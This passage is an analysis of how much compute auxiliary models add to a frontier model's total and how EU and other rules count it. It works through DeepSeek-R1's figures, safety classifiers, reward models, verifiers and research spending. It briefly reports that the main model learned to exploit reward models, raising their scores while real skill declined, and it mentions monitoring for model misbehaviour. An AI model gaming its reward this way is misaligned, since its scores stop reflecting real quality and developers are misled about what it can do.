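The 16% figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI does not define "total compute" where it gives the figure. The surrounding text describes checks on live outputs, including images and videos from Sora 2, so "total compute" most likely means the compute used to run the products. The figure is therefore not evidence that safety classifiers add 16% to a model's training compute.

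OpenAI has since given a clearer figure for a different kind of monitoring, which looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". The monitoring covers all use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, as well as training and evaluations in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools.

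Monitoring during training falls within the period that compute rules cover. In reinforcement learning, each token needs 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 of which go to generating the rollout. If monitoring adds 20% to generation compute alone, it adds about 5% to the total compute for rollouts and updates.

### An open guard model

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier for prompts in many languages. Its developers also finalized a constitution before generating any data. For each type of harm, the constitution lists what to block and which legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, legal discussion or support for victims. The developers divided each type into narrow subcategories and generated harmless examples that resemble harmful prompts in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

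The table estimates the compute for a guard model of this type. The average prompt length comes from Anthropic's traffic. All the other inputs are illustrative assumptions, not HaloGuard's own figures. The classifier has 8 billion parameters and trains for three passes over 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The classifier's base model was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens.

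| Item | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the examples | 2 × 7 × 10^10 × (50,000 × 1,000) | 7 × 10^18 |
| Training the classifier | 6 × 8 × 10^9 × (50,000 × 1,000 × 3) | 7.2 × 10^18 |
| Screening a million prompts | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × (10^6 × 19,323) | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Base-model compute | 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

On these assumptions, running the classifier uses more compute in total than training it after about 23,000 prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day would reach that number in just over half an hour. Training compute would remain small even with far more data, since the classifier would have to train on about 200 billion tokens to reach 0.1% of the EU's threshold.

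### Whether to exempt safety work

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of a model's reported compute any activities done only to reduce risks to society, provided these do not also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. If such work raised a model's reported compute, a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues accept that developers may present capability work as safety work, so they propose an itemised report in which developers would have to justify each exemption.

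Erben and colleagues warn against excluding training techniques from cumulative compute based on their purpose. They argue that safety and capability techniques are often hard to tell apart, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable. Such exemptions would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent.

Both approaches exclude the compute used for Anthropic's classifiers from the main model's total. The classifiers block answers and do not improve the main model, so they meet Casper and colleagues' condition for exclusion. Their compute is also excluded under Erben and colleagues' two questions, because it neither updates the main model's parameters nor produces inputs for its training. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats a separate safety filter as a separate model. The same reasoning applies to a probe, which depends on the main model's current state but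 contributes nothing to its training.

The harmless half of the constitution helps the system refuse fewer legitimate requests. It only corrects errors that the classifier itself introduces, and it gives the main model no new capabilities. An auditor who applies the word "only" strictly might still object, because fewer mistaken refusals make the product more useful.

The approaches differ if a developer uses the same classifier as a safety reward model. Erben and colleagues would then count the main model's updates and the compute used to run the frozen classifier. Casper and colleagues would exempt both if the developer could show that the training only reduced risk. That would be difficult to show because a model that learns to separate weapons questions from ordinary chemistry may also become better at answering the ordinary ones, an overlap that Erben and colleagues describe. Counting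 everything that changes the main model's weights is the more workable rule here, because an auditor can check it without judging the developer's intentions.

The concern about discouraging safety work applies more strongly to monitoring during training, which can take much more compute than training a classifier. If the monitor only alerts staff, both approaches would exclude its compute, and it resembles the diagnostic work that the EU exempts. But if the developer also uses the monitor's outputs to discard rollouts or lower their rewards, the monitor affects what the main model learns, and there is as strong a case for counting its compute as for counting any other reward model's.

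## What auxiliary models add to a reasoning model's total: DeepSeek-R1

Few developers disclose enough for an outsider to add up the training compute of the auxiliary models behind one main model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a partial exception. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it, and its supplement gives the chip-hours for each stage. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the supplement's text.

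### From V3-Base to R1

R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a pretrained base, V3-Base. DeepSeek took five steps from that base to R1:

1. It trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers fixed rules can check. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
2. R1-Zero wrote reasoning traces for thousands of problems, and V3 and human annotators tidied them up. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on these traces.
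3. It trained this copy with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
4. The trained copy wrote about 600,000 solutions that passed a check. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set, starting again from the base weights.
5. It trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. In the last 400 steps, reward models scored the answers to general questions.

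| Item | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Published total for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3-Base, outside that total | 2,783,000 | $5.57 million |

The R1 line covers 512 chips for roughly 80 hours. DeepSeek doesn't divide it between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

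More than two-thirds of the published total went into R1-Zero, which contributed outputs but no weights to R1. The same is true of the model from the third step. R1's own weights come from the base model, the last round of fine-tuning and the last round of reinforcement learning. A provider could therefore argue that the two earlier models were parents in distillation, whose training the EU exempts. A regulator could reply that they were stages of a single project, and that all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities should count. The choice makes little difference here, because the whole published total is only about 5% of the chip-hours for V3-Base.

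### The reward models

DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in the average score. The safety model learned from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Both models trained for one pass over their data, on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens.

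The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1, with 37 billion active parameters and an added layer that outputs a score. Assuming that the safety model does too, and that every answer filled the 8,192-token limit, training both took:

- tokens: (2 × 66,000 + 106,000) × 8,192 ≈ 1.95 × 10^9
- compute: 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.95 × 10^9 ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP

This is an upper limit, since most answers are shorter. At the speed of V3's pretraining, it would have taken about 350 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the published total. DeepSeek doesn't say whether that total includes it.

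The reward models also processed little text. Each step of reinforcement learning used 512 rollouts, so the last 400 steps produced about 205,000. If the reward models processed all of them, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they used 7.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The 264,000 V3 comparisons used for the pairs that DeepSeek kept took about as much compute, assuming 4,000 tokens each.

DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that the main model learns to exploit them during long reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes substantial compute. The helpfulness reward model had the same weakness. In one experiment, its scores kept rising while the main model got worse at competitive programming, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of training.

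That last stage still changed the model a good deal. Guo and colleagues report that it raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well answers suit users, from 62.1 to 87.6, but its score on the AIME mathematics competition only from 78.1 to 79.8. They don't separate the reward models' effect from that of the rest of the stage.

### What the accounts omit

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model, V3-Base, which cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data from the base model's cost.

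DeepSeek also prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but it doesn't give the hours this took or list evaluations or failed runs. The 5,000 hours for creating data may include V3's use as a judge, but this is unclear from the accounts.

### Why outside estimates were too high

In early 2025, before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute for pretraining. The estimate assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, based on an earlier DeepSeek paper, but the actual number was 512. Epoch AI had identified this assumption as the estimate's biggest uncertainty.

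With 10,400 steps, R1-Zero therefore learned from about 5.3 million rollouts. At 4,000 tokens each, the average that Epoch AI read from a chart of the first 8,000 steps, generating them and training on them took:

- 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 5.3 × 10^6 × 4,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.2% of the compute for pretraining. Rollouts grew longer late in training, but even an average of 20,000 tokens would bring the share only to about 1%. (Attention adds to this. Epoch AI reckons that at 4,000 tokens it doubles the compute for generating text with V3's design.)

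Erben and colleagues give 20% for R1's later stages, which matches the early estimate and so is probably too high as well. Those stages and R1-Zero together add about 5% to the base model's chip-hours.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning still has a much larger share when measured in chip-hours (3.8%) than in operations (0.2% to 1%). The difference comes from utilisation, because a model generates an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. On the operation counts above, R1-Zero's chips ran at 2% to 9% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while V3's pretraining reached about 35% by the same measure, helped by a faster number format. A provider that converted its reinforcement learning hours to FLOP at pretraining utilisation could overstate the FLOP severalfold.

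### An itemised total

R1 had no encoder and no purpose-trained verifier, so the figures for R1 understate the auxiliary compute a newer pipeline might need. The table adds up the compute for a project of about the same size with more auxiliary models. Every input is an illustrative assumption. The compute per rollout is the figure calculated for DeepSeekMath-V2, with eight written checks of each answer.

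| Item | Sum | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Rollouts and updates | 10^7 × 5.9 × 10^15 | 5.9 × 10^22 | 1.8% |
| Training a reward model | 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 0.01% |
| Training a verifier | 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Training an image encoder | 6 × 6 × 10^8 × 256 × 1.25 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
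| Training small classifiers | | Under 10^20 | Under 0.003% |
| **All auxiliary training** | | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.3% |
| Running a data filter | 2 × 10^8 × 1.5 × 10^14 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Running the verifier | 10^7 × 5.9 × 10^15 | 5.9 × 10^22 | 1.8% |
| **All auxiliary running** | | 8.9 × 10^22 | 2.7% |

The verifier accounts for most of the auxiliary training compute because it is trained by reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens of its own checks. The reward model is trained on 2 billion tokens of existing answers, and ten times as much data would not noticeably change the total.

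Under the EU guidelines, the encoder counts toward the total. The training of the reward model, the verifier and probably the classifiers is exempt, which removes compute equal to 0.9% of pretraining compute. Whether the compute used to run auxiliary models counts is unresolved. That compute equals 2.7% of pretraining compute, three times the exempt amount.

A reward model with its own pretraining would increase the auxiliary models' share of the total. Pretraining POLAR-7B took 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is unusually high for a reward model and equals 5% to 7% of the pretraining compute in the table.

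### Changing the assumptions

The allowances discussed so far for small items and estimation errors are 5% in the Frontier Model Forum's rules and the AI Office's draft, 20% in the study by Erben and colleagues, and 30% in the Commission's final guidelines, where it covers only uncertainty. The next table compares all compute for training and running auxiliary models with the main model's compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

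| Case | Main model's own compute | Auxiliary compute | Ratio | Allowances exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As itemised | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4% | None |
| Reinforcement learning equals pretraining | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 51% | 5%, 20% and 30% |
| Verifier trained ten times | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 12% | 5% |
| Verifier's base model pretrained separately | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 102% | 5%, 20% and 30% |

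**More reinforcement learning.** At 5.9 × 10^15 FLOP per rollout, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining at about 560 million rollouts, roughly a hundred times as many as R1-Zero used. The verifier checks every rollout, so the compute used to run it would also grow to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Auxiliary compute would pass 5% of the main model's compute at about 17 million rollouts, 20% at 125 million and 30% at 225 million.

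At 560 million rollouts, this hypothetical developer would report 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP if running the verifier doesn't count, and almost exactly 10^25, the EU's threshold, if it does. Auxiliary training would fall to 0.6% of the main model's own compute, so the exemption for training would hardly matter. Whether the model comes close to the threshold would depend on whether running the verifier counts, which the Commission left open.

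The 51% ratio assumes that a verifier model checks every rollout. If fixed rules could check nine-tenths of the rollouts, as they did for R1's reasoning tasks, the ratio would fall to about 6%. Reducing the number of checks from eight to one would have a similar effect.

Each training run of the verifier adds another 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The auxiliary models' addition to the total passes 5% with the third run, 20% with the twentieth and 30% with the thirty-first. DeepSeek retrained its proof verifier over several rounds but didn't say how many, and later rounds may need less data than the first. Thirty full runs look unlikely for a single project, though a verifier that trains continuously alongside the main model could use as much compute.

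A value function trains continuously, but R1 had none because DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use one. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a small comparison on mathematics problems in which an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A developer that chose PPO with a value function as large as the main model would need another 5.9 × 10^15 FLOP per rollout, three-quarters of it for updates to the value function. At 560 million rollouts, those updates would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the EU explicitly exempts.

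**A separately pretrained base.** The last case has the largest effect, though it involves no extra work on the verifier. If the developer makes the verifier from a checkpoint of its own main model, the total already includes the base model's compute. If it starts from a different model that took as much compute to pretrain, counting that pretraining doubles the total. Even the 9-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, pretrained with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would add 57%.

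The EU's exemption seems to cover this compute, while Casper and colleagues would count it unless the base model was free to download. Two developers with equally good verifiers could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of two. This is a strong practical reason to list base-model compute separately instead of adding it to the total.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

The case in which reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining is hypothetical, but the trend is in that direction. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI published with policy writers from Google DeepMind. The article estimates that compute for reasoning training had since grown tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pretraining. It adds that regulators' figures leave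 out the compute used for reward models.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites more than tenfold growth in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Reinforcement learning's share of total training compute can't be calculated from these ratios alone, because it also depends on the starting level. Tenfold growth would bring reinforcement learning to parity with pretraining if it started at 10% of pretraining compute, but not if it started at 1%.

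DeepSeek's own later work provides a better-documented comparison. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) puts the budget for all training after pretraining at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, compared with a published total of about 5% for R1. If DeepSeek had kept up tenfold growth every three to five months, reinforcement learning would have matched pretraining within four to seven months of R1-Zero. Instead, the reported share roughly doubled in eleven months, although "more than 10%" is only a lower limit. DeepSeek complains that open developers invest too little in post-training, so the leading closed developers may be much further along.

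The 10% is a share of cost, and chips do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, so the share in FLOP is probably smaller. If the share in FLOP were also 10%, and all of it went to rollouts and updates with a verifier checking each answer, the itemised project's auxiliary compute would be about 11% of the main model's own. V3.2 needed less checking than this assumes, because DeepSeek used fixed rules for reasoning tasks and tasks with tools, and used a generative reward model with separate criteria for each prompt only for general tasks. For the experimental version V3.2-Speciale, it added the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2.

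DeepSeek also used part of V3.2's compute budget to train models it did not release. It trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning, and used their answers to train the final model. DeepSeek doesn't report how much of the budget the specialists used. If they count as parent models in distillation, their training is exempt in the EU, and a good part of the growth in reinforcement learning could fall outside the reported total.

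Developers also run these stages more than once. Post-training for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about nine days because its developers repeated each stage with different settings to find the best ones. Pretraining still used most of the chip-hours, but the developers call the rest, which includes repeated evaluations, a "non-trivial share".

There are limits to how far more reinforcement learning helps. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how a model's success rate on held-out mathematics problems depends on the compute C used for reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

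- gain = largest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Assuming for simplicity that B is 1, ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points. The paper's largest run, 100,000 chip-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, closely followed a curve fitted to its first half.

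The curve applies to one model and one set of problems. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and harder problems would presumably leave a model more to learn. A developer that wants to keep increasing reinforcement learning thus has a reason to look for new tasks. Fixed rules can't check many of these, such as proofs and long-form writing. If developers train on such tasks, the compute for running verifiers could grow faster than the number of rollouts.

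### Final runs and the rest of research

Even a complete account of a model's training would cover a minority of what its developer spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, compares the cost of final runs, including training after pretraining, with total spending on research compute at three companies. The figures for two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their stock market filings.

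| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, an assumed utilisation and an assumed chip price. About 40% of MiniMax's estimate comes from a single video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the operations is probably smaller.

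The remainder includes experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and auxiliary models, but nobody outside the companies knows the auxiliary models' share. OpenAI's remainder was about 9.4 times the cost of its final runs. If auxiliary models made up a hypothetical 5% of it, they cost 47% as much as the final runs. In the itemised project, auxiliary compute was 4% of the main model's own. The same ratio at OpenAI would put auxiliary models at only 0.4% of the remainder. The published figures are compatible with either share.

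The EU guidelines would exempt most of the remaining compute as research, while Casper and colleagues would count much more of it. The two totals would therefore differ far more because of experiments and discarded models than because of reward models.

No closed frontier developer appears to have published itemised figures for its auxiliary models. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and they hope for more data when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. The filings from MiniMax and Z.ai gave a total for research compute, and Denain and Wu had to work out how much of it went to final runs. Similar filings from the American companies would narrow the range for total research compute, but they would not show how much compute a developer used to train or run a verifier.
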